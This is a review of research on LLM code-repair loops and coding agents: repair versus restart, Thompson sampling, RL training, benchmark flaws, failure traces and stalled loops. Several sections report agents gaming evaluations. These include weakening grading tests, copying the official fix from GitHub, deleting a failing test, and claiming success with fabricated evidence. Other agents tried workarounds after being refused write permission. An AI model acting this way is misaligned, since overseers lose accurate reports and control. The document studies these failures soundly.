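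The success rate of repair can fall from round to round even if the model's ability stays the same, because the programs it can repair leave the pool. Suppose 100 programs have failed, and the model has a 50% chance per round of repairing each of 50 of them and no chance of repairing the rest. On average, it repairs 25 in the first round, 12 or 13 of the remaining 75 in the second, and about 6 of the remaining 62 in the third. Its success rate falls from 25% to 17% and then to 10%. Fresh attempts lose their easy cases in the same way, so the decline in repair success alone isn't enough for an operator to decide when to switch.

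### Choosing which program to repair

Restarting at a fixed point doesn't account for how close the current program is to passing. In *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024) use a method called REx, in which the harness chooses before every call whether to repair any of the programs written so far or start a new one. REx balances repairing the program that passes the most tests against repairing one that has had fewer repairs.

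REx uses Thompson sampling, a standard way to choose among options whose chances of success are unknown. For each program, the harness keeps a probability distribution over the chance that a repair of it will pass every test. If the program passes a fraction h of the tests and N repairs of it have failed, the distribution is

Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N)

A Beta distribution covers the values between 0 and 1. A larger first number moves it towards 1, and a larger second number moves it towards 0. The constant C sets how much the test results count. Before each call, the harness takes these steps:

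1. Draw one random value from each program's distribution.
2. Ask the model to repair the program with the highest value.
3. If the repair passes, stop. If not, add 1 to the old program's N and add the repaired program to the list.

The harness represents a fresh attempt as an empty program. The prior for its chance of success is Beta(1, 1), which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and the harness updates it the same way as for the other programs.

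The faulty function from the earlier example passes two of its three visible tests, so h = 2/3. With C = 20, which worked well across the benchmarks, the average of the function's distribution is (1 + C·h) / (2 + C + N), or 0.65 before any repair. (The paper prints 2C in the denominator, but the two numbers in the distribution add up to 2 + C + N.) The average falls to 0.53 after five failed repairs and 0.45 after ten. The empty program, after the one failed call that produced this function, averages 0.33. REx is therefore more likely to keep repairing, but because it draws random values, it still makes a fresh attempt now and then. These averages are far too optimistic as forecasts, but they only have to rank the options.

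Tang and colleagues tested REx with GPT-4 on APPS, visual puzzles and a software verification task. They compared it with three fixed strategies: always repairing the best program so far, expanding the repair tree level by level, and repairing a set number of initial programs in turn. REx needed about half as many calls as the alternatives on APPS competition problems and a fifth to a half as many on the verification task. On introductory APPS problems it saved no calls, and always repairing the best program ranked first. The call limits were high, at up to 300 per APPS problem, and by the end REx had solved only modestly more problems than the other methods.

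They also found that Olausson and colleagues' advice to start with many programs doesn't always hold. Among strategies that start with a set number of programs, larger numbers worked better on the puzzles and the verification task, but smaller numbers worked better on APPS. Much of REx's appeal is that nobody has to choose this number in advance.

The method relies on the fraction of tests passed to indicate how close a program is to correct. With three visible tests, a program that special-cases two of them looks as promising as one with a single small bug. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) introduces *CodeTriage*, which instead learns to choose among proposed edits based on their content.

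*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) argues that an ordinary repair loop already approximates Thompson sampling, because the model takes its earlier failures into account when it writes the next program. If so, a separate selection rule would add little. The evidence is indirect, however, and models in Adnan and Kuhn's trace experiment often returned exactly the same code, which fits poorly with the paper's argument.

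### Why an average success rate misleads

An operator might hope to work out from the success rate of one fresh call how many are needed. Adnan and Kuhn's later experiment, which gave models six more calls on tasks that an ordinary repair loop had failed, shows why this goes wrong. For the 72B model there were 214 such tasks, and one fresh call solved 6.9% of them on average. If every task had that same chance, six calls would solve

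1 − (1 − 0.069)⁶ = 0.35

or 35% of the tasks. In fact they solved 34 tasks, or 15.9%.

The calculation fails because the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose one task in six had a 42% chance of success per call and the rest had none. One call would then solve about 7% of the tasks, and six would solve about 16%, close to the real figures. After six calls, almost every solvable task would be solved, and another six would add less than one percentage point. The true spread of difficulty is surely less extreme, but it must be wide.

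A run of failed fresh attempts is evidence that further fresh attempts will also fail, but new information may still help. Repair with a trace solved more of these tasks than fresh attempts did. For the 7B model, the two methods solved nearly the same number, as did feedback and fresh attempts for İşcan's small models.

### A rule for repairing and restarting

For short programs, a sensible default is to repair a failed program once or twice and then restart. Both Arimbur's results and the three-program limit in Zheng and colleagues' experiment support this. A crash is almost always worth a first repair. An assertion failure is too, if the model sees the failing input with the expected and actual outputs, but the model should reason about the cause before it edits the code.

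The default should change with the circumstances:

- Restart early if a repair returns the same code, or if it passes no more tests than before. At temperature 0, unchanged code produces the same prompt again, so the next round will probably fail in the same way.
- Allow further repairs while the number of passing tests keeps rising, since the program may be close to a solution.
- Use fresh attempts from the start when only hidden tests fail or when the model has probably chosen the wrong algorithm. With a small model, they are at least as good as repair in most of these experiments.
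- If several fresh attempts fail in the same way, change the input instead of drawing more. The harness could add a trace, use another model or ask for a different plan. *Blueprint2Code*, a system that plans before it codes, moves to its next-best plan after five failed repairs, though two would probably be enough.

A restart should remove the failed code from the prompt, but the harness should keep the best program so far in case the new ones are worse. With a budget of about twenty calls, writing several programs from scratch and repairing each once is safer than repairing one or two programs many times.

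An operator with logs can do better than any default by testing both options on a sample of failed tasks. The harness can run one repair and one fresh attempt for each task, then compare successes per unit of cost, separately for crashes and assertion failures. Repeating this on the tasks that remain after each round shows when repair stops being worth its cost for that model and kind of work.

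## How coding agents repair whole repositories and where runs go wrong

When a model repairs a single function, the harness runs the tests and returns the failure. An agent repairing a whole repository has to do much of this work itself. It usually starts from a bug report without a failing test, in a project that may have thousands of files, and chooses at every step what to read, edit or run.

### The repair loop in a repository

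A run on a bug report usually involves five kinds of work, and agents often return to an earlier one:

1. Reproduce the failure. The project's own tests usually missed the bug, so the agent writes a short script that triggers it.
2. Find the cause. The agent searches the repository and reads files until it has a likely location.
3. Edit the code, sometimes in several files.
4. Choose which tests to run. A large project's full test suite can take too long to run after every edit.
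5. Decide whether to submit the patch or keep working.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares two agents on a SWE-bench Verified task in which a Django function for displaying decimal numbers lost precision. The fix was one line. Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and ran several checks before submitting a correct patch. GPT-4, in the same harness, also found the right file, but it made many edits, caused 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. The two runs took 37 and 36 actions.

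A patch can fix the bug and break something else, so SWE-bench grades each patch with two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass after the repair, while pass-to-pass tests already pass and must still pass afterward. The agent can't see the fail-to-pass tests, so it has to write its own, despite the risks of self-written tests. In *FrogNano*, a report on a small coding agent of that name, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that 24.8% of the agent's failed runs on SWE-bench Verified broke something that had worked before. In another 69.8%, the agent never fixed the reported bug.

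The agent also has to keep track of a long history, and every file it reads and every command's output takes up space in the model's context. Some harnesses handle this by compaction, in which the model summarises the run so far and continues from the summary. When Kim and colleagues limited FrogNano's context to about 16,000 tokens, compaction occurred in 87% of runs, typically four times in each. With about 64,000 tokens, the agent performed as well as with 131,000, but compaction occurred in only 4% of the 64,000-token runs. This mostly shows that the runs were short enough to fit, and is weak evidence that summaries preserve what an agent needs.

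### Training a model to use test results

Reinforcement learning can train a model for a repair loop. The model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Tests can supply the scores, so people don't have to grade the attempts.

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, an early example, trained Llama 3.1 models on about 12,700 programming-contest problems. Each attempt went as follows:

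1. The model read a problem and wrote a program.
2. The harness ran the program on public tests. If any failed, it added the results to the conversation and asked for another program, up to a total of three.
3. Once a program passed the public tests, or the model had used all three tries, the harness also ran private tests.
4. The model received a reward of 1 if its final program passed every test and −1 if it didn't. Any reply without valid code cost 0.2.
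5. A training algorithm called PPO compared the reward with a prediction of it, then made replies that had done better than predicted more likely.

Without the private tests, a model could have earned the reward by special-casing the public tests, whose expected outputs appeared in the feedback.

The training also penalised replies that the original model would have been unlikely to give:

R = r − β log(π(a | c) / ρ(a | c))

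Here r is the reward from the tests, a is the reply and c is the conversation so far. The model in training gives the reply probability π, and the original model gives it probability ρ. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty that stops the model in training from moving too far from the original.

The table compares fresh attempts with the repair loop on the test problems of CodeContests. Both methods could generate three programs and submit one.

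| Model | Fresh attempts | Repair loop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 24.3% |

Before training, the repair loop was no better than fresh attempts, as in most of the previous section's results. After training, it was ahead by 6 points for the small model and 10 for the large one. Training the 70B model on single attempts, without feedback, raised its repair-loop score to only 32.9%. Fine-tuning on successful runs didn't help (27.2%), so the gain seems to have required practice with the loop.

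To check whether the trained models used the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with results from a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The models then repaired fewer programs, and the shortfall grew with more rounds. However, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded fell only slightly. Training had therefore also taught the models to vary their programs more, which helps even when the feedback is useless. Before training, the models often returned the same code again.

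Training helped less when the model could generate more programs. When the 70B model could generate 100 programs and submit ten, training raised its score only from 50.3% to 54.5%.

### FrogNano and training on repositories

Kim and colleagues trained FrogNano to repair repositories, whereas contest problems require only one program. They started with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it on about 1,500 tasks that other models had written for real projects. Each task had a problem statement, a correct patch and hidden tests. The harness checked that the hidden tests failed before the patch and passed after it, and that the project's existing tests still passed.

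The tasks also had to be of the right difficulty for the model at that point in its training. The model attempted each task eight times, and the training algorithm compared each attempt's reward R with the group:

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If four of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an A of 1 and each failure gets −1. If only one succeeds, it gets about 2.6 and the failures each get about −0.4. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

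Kim and colleagues therefore revised tasks until the current model could solve them some of the time. In one example, they changed only the problem statement and kept the code, the correct patch and the tests the same. The task involved finding the narrowest interval that contains a given share of the data. The model never succeeded when the statement omitted whether the endpoints counted. Half its attempts succeeded when the statement specified this, and all succeeded when the statement instead gave the class, the method, a failing input and the error. A repair task's description can evidently account for much of its difficulty.

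The reward was 1 for a patch that passed all the tests, minus a deduction if the run was long. A correct patch earned 0.5 if the agent ran out of time or tokens, and a wrong patch earned nothing. Over five training stages with about 300 new tasks each, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 39.4% to 49.1%, 53.1%, 56.7%, 59.1% and finally 61.5%.

That improvement overstates the gain in general repair ability. Kim and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified to choose which version of the model to keep, so the final score may be slightly too high. FrogNano scored 37.6% on SWE-bench Pro and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench, which were not used to choose the version. The team also trained the model in Leaf, a harness they had built for small models. In a different harness, the original model scored 43.8% and FrogNano scored 56.4%. That gain of 12.6 points is a little over half the gain in Leaf, so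 the model probably learned, in part, how to work with Leaf.

Training increased the share of runs in which the agent checked its work at least once, from 53.4% to 94.3%.

### FrogNano's attempts to game the score

A model trained to pass tests may learn to raise its score without solving the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Kim and colleagues looked for this in 2,499 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Simple rules flagged 546 runs, and language models then judged which of them were real attempts at reward hacking. Most were not. For example, many agents had read old commits to find when a bug first appeared, which is ordinary debugging.

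The paper gives inconsistent rates for these attempts: 2.5% in the main text, 3.07% in a caption, and 1.2% (31 confirmed runs) in the appendix. In most of the confirmed runs, the agent weakened the tests that would grade its patch. These changes had no effect because the grading software restored the original test files.

The paper also states that no attempt succeeded, but its appendix describes one that did. In a Django task, the agent downloaded the project's official fix and the new tests from GitHub, submitted a patch with the same code change, and passed. Its final message was "Fix verified correct. Task complete." Restoring the test files can't prevent this, so an evaluation also has to block access to the published fix. The audit covered only evaluation runs, so it doesn't show whether the agent earned rewards this way during training.

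### Current scores and faulty tests

Agents' scores on repository benchmarks have risen quickly. OpenAI reports that frontier models went from passing 23.3% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro to passing 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI no longer recommends this benchmark or SWE-bench Verified, because its audits found too many faulty tasks in both.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct patches. For example, a test may call a new function by a name that the issue never mentions, so an agent can pass only by guessing the name. These faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, and the other 362 tasks weren't audited. OpenAI also found that frontier models could reproduce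 some of the original fixes, which they had probably seen in training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and found about 30% of its tasks broken. If that share holds for the public tasks, an agent that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%. A score of 80.3% would then mean the agent passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passes may be lucky guesses, and others may come from copying. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

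Faulty tests lower an agent's score, while remembered or copied fixes raise it, and nobody knows how much these effects cancel out. A score of 80% therefore doesn't show that an agent would fix 80% of the bugs in a private project. Experiments that change only one part of an agent, such as those on debuggers and generated tests, are less affected because both versions are tested on the same faulty tasks.

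### How a failed run unfolds

A benchmark score gives the share of runs that failed but not when they went wrong. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs by seven models in three harnesses on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench to trace when failures began. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each of the 1,184 failed runs, and two people checked the run and settled the final labels.

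They marked three points in each failed run:

- The decisive error is the mistake that led to the failure, which need not be the agent's earliest mistake. Its median position was step 7.
- Lock-in is the point after which the agent never got back on course. The median was around step 12.
- The first visible sign is the earliest output that showed something was wrong. The median was around step 16, among runs that had such a sign.

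The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive mistake typically came in the first third of the run. Within a run, the agent had a median of only one step to recover between the error and lock-in, even though the median steps for those two events are about five apart. (The difference between two medians needn't equal the median difference.) In 39% of failed runs there was no gap, while in 239 runs the agent had more than ten steps.

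In one run, GPT-5 tried to change into a project's folder, but the command failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and began building a website in the wrong folder. The decisive error came at step 2, and the agent became locked into it at step 6. No command returned an error for the next 16 steps. At step 23, when the agent tried to commit its work, Git reported that the folder wasn't a repository.

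Zhao and colleagues define "lock-in" by what the agent did afterwards, so recovery may still have been possible at that point. In the website example, the agent could presumably have copied its files into the right folder at step 23. The people who labelled lock-in also knew that the run had failed.

The study also tested whether a second model could catch failures as they happened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginning of a run and judged whether it had already passed lock-in. Its alarms were usually right (82% precision), but it caught only 18.2% of the runs that had passed lock-in. Giving it the task's requirements as well as the task's name raised this to 28.8%, so it still missed most of them. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

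### Why the decisive errors happened

Zhao and colleagues assigned each decisive error to one cause.

| Cause | What the agent did | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | Acted on an assumption that it hadn't checked | 30.7% |
| Knowledge gap | Lacked knowledge of the subject, a tool or a programming interface | 24.0% |
| Neglected requirement | Ignored or forgot an explicit instruction | 14.9% |
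| Limited capability | Chose a reasonable plan but couldn't carry it out | 8.8% |
| Environment | Met an obstacle outside its control | 8.8% |
| Misread output | Misunderstood a result or an error message | 4.4% |
| Ignored signal | Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Premature action | Acted before making a basic check | 3.7% |
| Other | | 0.6% |

In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed, or could have obtained it with a simple check, but didn't use it properly. These runs involved a false premise, a neglected requirement, misread output, an ignored signal or a premature action. Lack of knowledge or ability accounted for 32.8%. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to create a shared folder with `sudo`, which runs other commands with administrator rights. The output showed that `sudo` wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission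 to create the folder and created it elsewhere, where it was useless for the task.

FrogNano's failures on SWE-bench Verified look similar. Among the runs that never fixed the bug, 38.8% targeted the wrong cause or the wrong part of the program, and 31.5% misread the task. The misreadings tended to appear around step 10. In one, the agent read "−1 hour 30 minutes" as −60 + 30 minutes instead of −90. Edits to the wrong part of the program appeared around step 40. In the rarest failures, which came after step 80, the agent usually submitted a patch it had already acknowledged was incomplete.

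### What agents do after an error

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs made at least one error and recovered from it. The median recovery took 5 steps, while the median failed attempt took 12. Successful and failed runs were about equally likely to contain a visible error signal (74% and 72%). But among runs with a signal, 92% of the successful ones responded to at least one before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of the failed ones.

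That gap probably exaggerates the difference in how attentive the agents were. In a failed run, a response counts only if it comes before lock-in. Half of the failed runs had at most one step between the decisive error and lock-in, and often the first visible sign came after lock-in. A successful run has no lock-in, so a response at any time counts.

The next table shows what agents mainly did after lock-in. The last column gives each behaviour's share of all steps after that point.

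| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Median steps | Share of wasted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that couldn't change the outcome | 28% | 9 | 15% |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 21 | 39% |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 2 | 4% |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 17 | 29% |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 8 | 13% |

The most damaging behaviour was repairing the wrong problem. These agents detected that something had gone wrong and made plausible fixes, but they had misdiagnosed the cause.

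Fabricated success appeared in 26% of failed runs, including runs where it wasn't the main behaviour. In 84% of these cases it began at or after lock-in, so Zhao and colleagues treat it as a response to failure rather than a cause. An unattended agent's claim of success is therefore least reliable when the repair has gone wrong.

The exact percentages may not apply to current agents, because the models tested date mostly from 2025 and succeeded in only 34% of runs. They include Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study also left out runs that timed out or ended abnormally, so it probably undercounts cases where the agent made no progress before time ran out. Still, errors in using available information were the largest group of failures for all 21 combinations of model and harness, making up 44% to 80%.

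### Comparing successful and failed runs on the same task

Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and every agent's failed runs were longer on average, by between 14% and 112%. Task difficulty could explain this pattern, because harder tasks take more steps and agents fail at them more often, so length alone may not be a useful warning sign.

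They then compared successful and failed runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. Here the result reversed. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks. This comparison has a weakness too, because the successes and failures on a task came from different agents, and the better agents may tend to take more steps. Either way, you can't tell from length alone whether a run is going well.

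How agents used their steps was more informative. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (correlation 0.68), as did agents that spent more of their steps on checks (0.50). Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). These correlations compare whole agents, not runs on the same task, so the strongest models may read first and check more but also succeed for other reasons. One agent solved 78% of the tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on checks.

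The FrogNano report's comparison is better because it covers successful and failed runs by the same model version on the same training task. Successful runs were 8.1 percentage points more likely to include a test after the final edit. Reading before the first edit was about equally common in both, so the link between early reading and success may mostly reflect differences between models. Confident final messages were a poor guide to success, since they appeared in 65.1% of the failed runs. An operator can easily check the log for a test after the last edit, though a missing test doesn't prove the patch is wrong.

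Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that the model mattered more than the harness, increasingly so as models improved. Changing the harness moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 19.4 points, Claude 4 Sonnet's by 3.8 and Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.9. But the harness made a large difference for some other models. In Zhao and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate ranged from 19% to 40% depending on the harness. The small model behind FrogNano scored 37.2% in the Leaf harness but 8.3% in an elaborate one, where about 96% of its runs reached the turn limit.

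All 19 agents failed the same twelve tasks, even though each official fix changed at most ten lines in a single file. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the best agents' runs on these tasks. The agents found the right file every time, but in ten of the twelve tasks they changed the wrong part of the design or misjudged how far the fix should reach. One bug was in Matplotlib, a plotting library, which doubles a figure's resolution on certain screens. Saving the figure stored the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time a user saved and reopened it. The official fix restores the original value before saving. The best agent edited four files to try to stop the doubling on screen.

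Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute these failures to weak reasoning about how the parts of a program fit together. The Matplotlib case supports that explanation, but they judged the agents against the official fixes and tests. OpenAI found many faulty tests in tasks that models repeatedly failed, so the tests for some of the twelve tasks may have rejected patches that worked.

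## Repair loops that never converge and knowing when to stop

A repair loop converges when it reaches a program that passes the tests. Some loops never converge and run until they hit a limit on rounds, steps or tokens. The model may keep returning the same code, alternate between two errors, misidentify the cause of the failure or act on an outdated test result. It may also be working on a fault it can't fix, such as a missing permission. Extra rounds sometimes help the model find the right cause, but they don't help when only an administrator can grant the permission.

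### Repetition, alternation and wrong causes

The earlier function that sums everything in even positions returns 54 for `[30, 13, 24, 321]`, where the test expects 0. Suppose that the model responds to the failure by renaming a variable:

```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum(value for i, value in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 == 0)
```

The function returns 54 again, so the model gets the same message and no new information to change its next attempt. Execution traces made such repeats less common in Adnan and Kuhn's experiments but didn't eliminate them. Agents can also get stuck without editing any code. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents at Meta, gives the example of an agent that keeps reading the same unchanged file.

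Alternation is harder to spot because the code changes in every round. For example, the loop version of the function checks for odd numbers correctly but runs one position too far. The table shows how a model could go back and forth over where the range should end.

| Program | End of the range | Failure | Visible tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | `len(lst) + 1` | `IndexError` on lists of four numbers | 1 of 3 |
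| Repair 1 | `len(lst) - 1` | Returns 6 instead of 9 for five threes | 2 of 3 |
| Repair 2 | `len(lst) + 1` | `IndexError` on lists of four numbers | 1 of 3 |
| Repair 3 | `len(lst) - 1` | Returns 6 instead of 9 for five threes | 2 of 3 |

Each repair removes the latest error and brings back the one before it. The correct end, `len(lst)`, lies between the two that the model keeps trying. To detect this loop, the harness has to compare each program with all the earlier ones. If it checks only the previous one, the code will look new every time and seem to improve every other round. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), a study of refactoring by coding agents, defines two measures that could help detect such loops in larger programs. One counts the pieces of code that an agent deleted and later brought back, and the other is the share of its latest edits that change code it had already changed.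 An agent working carefully also returns to the same code, so a high value is only a warning that it may be stuck.

A model with the wrong diagnosis may never repeat itself. Suppose it decides the 54 comes from adding up the wrong positions. It switches to the odd positions, and the function returns 334. It then goes back to the even positions but skips the first one, and the function returns 24. Each round produces new code and a new wrong answer, so a check for repetition finds nothing. But the original function passed two of the three visible tests and neither repair passes any, which suggests the model is moving away from the solution.

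### How often loops stall

In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three open-weight models in six harnesses on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of the 1,800 runs, 1,100 failed. Two Claude models independently assigned each failure to the first matching category in a fixed list of five. No-progress loops and exhausted budgets were the largest category, with 386 failures (35.1%).

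The two reviewers agreed on only 784 of the 1,100 failures, and a further Claude review settled the rest, so the counts are uncertain. The loop category also mixes agents that were repeating themselves with agents that were still making progress when the budget ran out. Another 129 failed runs (11.7%) submitted a patch that changed none of the files in the official fix. Because loops came earlier in the list of categories, some of the 386 runs counted as loops were probably working in the wrong place too.

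The share of failures that were loops or exhausted budgets depended heavily on the combination of model and harness. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, it was 95% in the SWE-agent harness but 32% in OpenHands. The other two models had shares of 35% and 25% in SWE-agent, so the harness alone doesn't explain the 95%. Stalled runs also used many tokens. Qwen3-Coder-Next used 87.8 million tokens per solved task in SWE-agent, where it solved 22 tasks, and 15.6 million in OpenHands, where it solved 63. Some of these differences may reflect the harnesses' step and time limits, which weren't equivalent, and the researchers kept only one run per task and combination.

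*Debugging the Debuggers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller share. Two engineers reviewed 257 failed runs and identified one main cause for each. Of these runs, 102 came from SWE-bench, 106 from business workflows and 49 from cloud service operations.

| Main cause | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent didn't check its result properly | 83 |
| It mishandled a failed tool or command | 47 |
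| It changed the wrong thing or left the work in the wrong state | 42 |
| It submitted too early or submitted incomplete work | 35 |
| It repeated ineffective actions without progress | 26 |
| It didn't resolve a problem in its environment | 24 |

Loops account for about 10% of these failures and environment problems for 9%. Each failure has only one label, and an agent that mishandles a failed command may also repeat it, so some loops could be counted under other labels.

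In *Wink*, Nanda and colleagues had a language model classify about 43,000 real sessions at Meta, both successful and failed. The model found loops in 5.21% of them. A typical sign was an agent repeating the same or a similar tool call three or more times in a row. Developers were present and could interrupt a stuck agent, unlike in an unattended run.

In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, Lee (2026) followed a system that wrote browser tests for a large web application and repaired them when they failed. Over 126 days, the system produced 300 reports on ten families of test scenarios. Three families never converged, but only one is clear evidence of an endless loop, because the table of outcomes lists no retries for the other two.

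That family produced 113 consecutive reports without a runnable test. One agent in the system planned sensible scenarios, and a second was supposed to turn them into code, but the software could not extract any code from the second agent's replies. The system retried up to 16 times in a cycle, which could achieve little because there was no program to repair. Checking each reply for code would have exposed the fault at the first attempt.

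In one of the seven families that converged, a navigation test kept failing until the agent deleted it on the seventh retry. The remaining tests passed, and the system reported completion. Lee's abstract gives an average of 4.4 repair rounds to convergence, but the 3.4 in the results table is correct, because it is the average of the outcomes listed for the seven families.

### How an old trace can undo a correct repair

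A model can also break working code because the harness gives it a test result from an earlier version. One HumanEval task asks for a function that moves each letter four places along the alphabet. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, describe a case that runs roughly like this:

1. The first program moves letters 12 places. A test reports that `encrypt('hi')` returned `'tu'` when it should have returned `'lm'`.
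2. The model changes the shift to 4, and the function now returns `'lm'`.
3. The harness shows the model the first report again, as if it described the new program.
4. The model changes the shift back to 12.

The old report still has the right expected value and is wrong only about what the current program returns. A harness could send an outdated report by, for example, reusing a saved one or passing on the result of a slow test that finishes after the next edit.

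To measure the harm, Gao and colleagues gave two Qwen2.5 models correct programs for 27 tasks and varied the message sent with them. They ran each model five times per task with each kind of message, and the model could return the program unchanged. The table shows how often each model ended up with a wrong program.

| Message shown with the correct program | 7B model (of 135 runs) | 14B model (of 135 runs) |
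|---|---|---|
| Current verdict only | 0 | 4 |
| Current trace | 5 | 4 |
| No test information | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text as long as a trace | 2 | 17 |
| Old trace from a wrong program | 12 | 34 |

For the 14B model, old traces led to wrong programs in 25% of runs, compared with 3% for current traces, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.034). But neutral text also led the model to break 17 correct programs, and the difference between old traces and neutral text was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from giving the model a long message and a chance to edit.

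The harness can avoid using outdated test results by storing a hash of the code with each one. A hash is a short value calculated from the text, and in practice any edit changes it. Before showing a result to the model, the harness hashes the current program and reruns the tests if the new hash differs from the stored one. It should check the tests the same way, since changing a test can also make a result out of date.

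When Gao and colleagues applied this check to the recorded runs, it caught all 46 cases in which an old trace led to a wrong program. That result was guaranteed, because every old trace came from different code. The check can't stop a model from breaking correct code for other reasons, as the 14B model did in 35 other runs.

Some of that damage comes from how harnesses read replies. In five runs the 7B model replied `STATUS: DONE` without any code, and the experiment counted the missing program as a failure. Gao and colleagues suggest giving the model an explicit choice between keeping the program, replacing it and asking for help. The harness should also keep the last program that passed its checks, so that a bad edit can't destroy it.

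Further rounds can break correct programs even when every test result is current. In another experiment, the 7B model started from wrong programs for 30 tasks and had to make three revisions, even if it had already succeeded. With current traces, 123 of 150 runs had a correct program after the first revision, but only 101 did after the second, which fixed 4 programs and broke 26.

Gao and colleagues describe this with a simple equation. If q is the share of programs that are correct, α the chance that a revision repairs a wrong program, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one, the share changes by

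(1 − q)α − qβ

The change is negative when q exceeds α / (α + β). In the second revision, α was 4/27, or about 0.15, and β was 26/123, or about 0.21. Revising every program would therefore do harm on average if more than about 41% were already correct, and 82% were correct before that revision. A loop that stops when the tests pass avoids most of this damage because it revises only the programs that still fail.

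Protecting working programs may also prevent some repairs. In a later trial, the harness accepted a new program only if it passed an extra set of tests, and otherwise kept the old one. The model then broke none of 135 correct programs, compared with 13 without these protections. But it repaired fewer wrong ones, 93 of 135 instead of 100, perhaps because the harness rejected partial improvements that could have led to a full repair. Both differences could be due to chance. Trials on 24 bugs in real projects produced too few completed repairs to settle the question.

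### Faults that the agent cannot fix

A fault in an agent's environment can make a repair impossible. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImpasseBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents notice this. It takes 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and adds twelve faults to the agents' environments. Most of the faults apply to every task, and the rest apply to all but a few.

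| Type of fault | Faults | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent barrier | Read-only file system; no disk space; unreadable source code; no permission to change the source; missing library that it can't install; sandbox lost early in the run | Check for a way around the problem within its permissions, then report that it needs outside help |
| Blocked testing | Unreadable tests; damaged Python installation; sandbox lost after an edit | Save any useful changes and state that they are untested |
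| Temporary fault | Git command that fails once; sandbox that fails twice | Try again and continue |
| Mistaken task | Reported bug already fixed | Check the behaviour and report the mismatch |

Eight models attempted the tasks with and without the faults, in 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each. They could run commands, edit files and end the run with a report. The report had a field for stating that the agent hadn't verified the patch, so an agent could always end a run honestly. In half the runs, the agents also had a tool for asking a person for help, with instructions to use it for persistent problems they couldn't solve.

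For each fault, the researchers wrote a rule for when the agent had seen enough evidence to know what was wrong. One failure was often not enough. For a missing library, for example, the rule also required a failed attempt to install it. For a lost sandbox, it required three failed calls in a row, because in the temporary version of that fault the sandbox recovered after two.

In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in the project sqlparse, but only the administrator could change the source folder. The system refused the agent's first edit. The agent then looked up who owned the folder, tried to change the permissions, and failed again. By step 5 it had enough evidence to conclude that it needed outside help, but it kept trying to write to the folder, edited a separate copy, and continued until it reached the step limit.

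When agents faced a persistent barrier and had no help tool, they gathered enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. Yet 33.5% of these runs used up their budget. In matched pairs of runs where both agents had enough evidence, providing the help tool cut the share that used up the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the average number of further calls from 38.9 to 17.5. Some agents also tried unsafe workarounds, and every detected attempt came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

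The rule checks whether certain outputs appeared in the run. A model may fail to connect those outputs, so these figures don't prove that the models understood the evidence and ignored it. Some of the improvement may also come from the tool's instructions, which told agents that handing over an unfinished task was acceptable.

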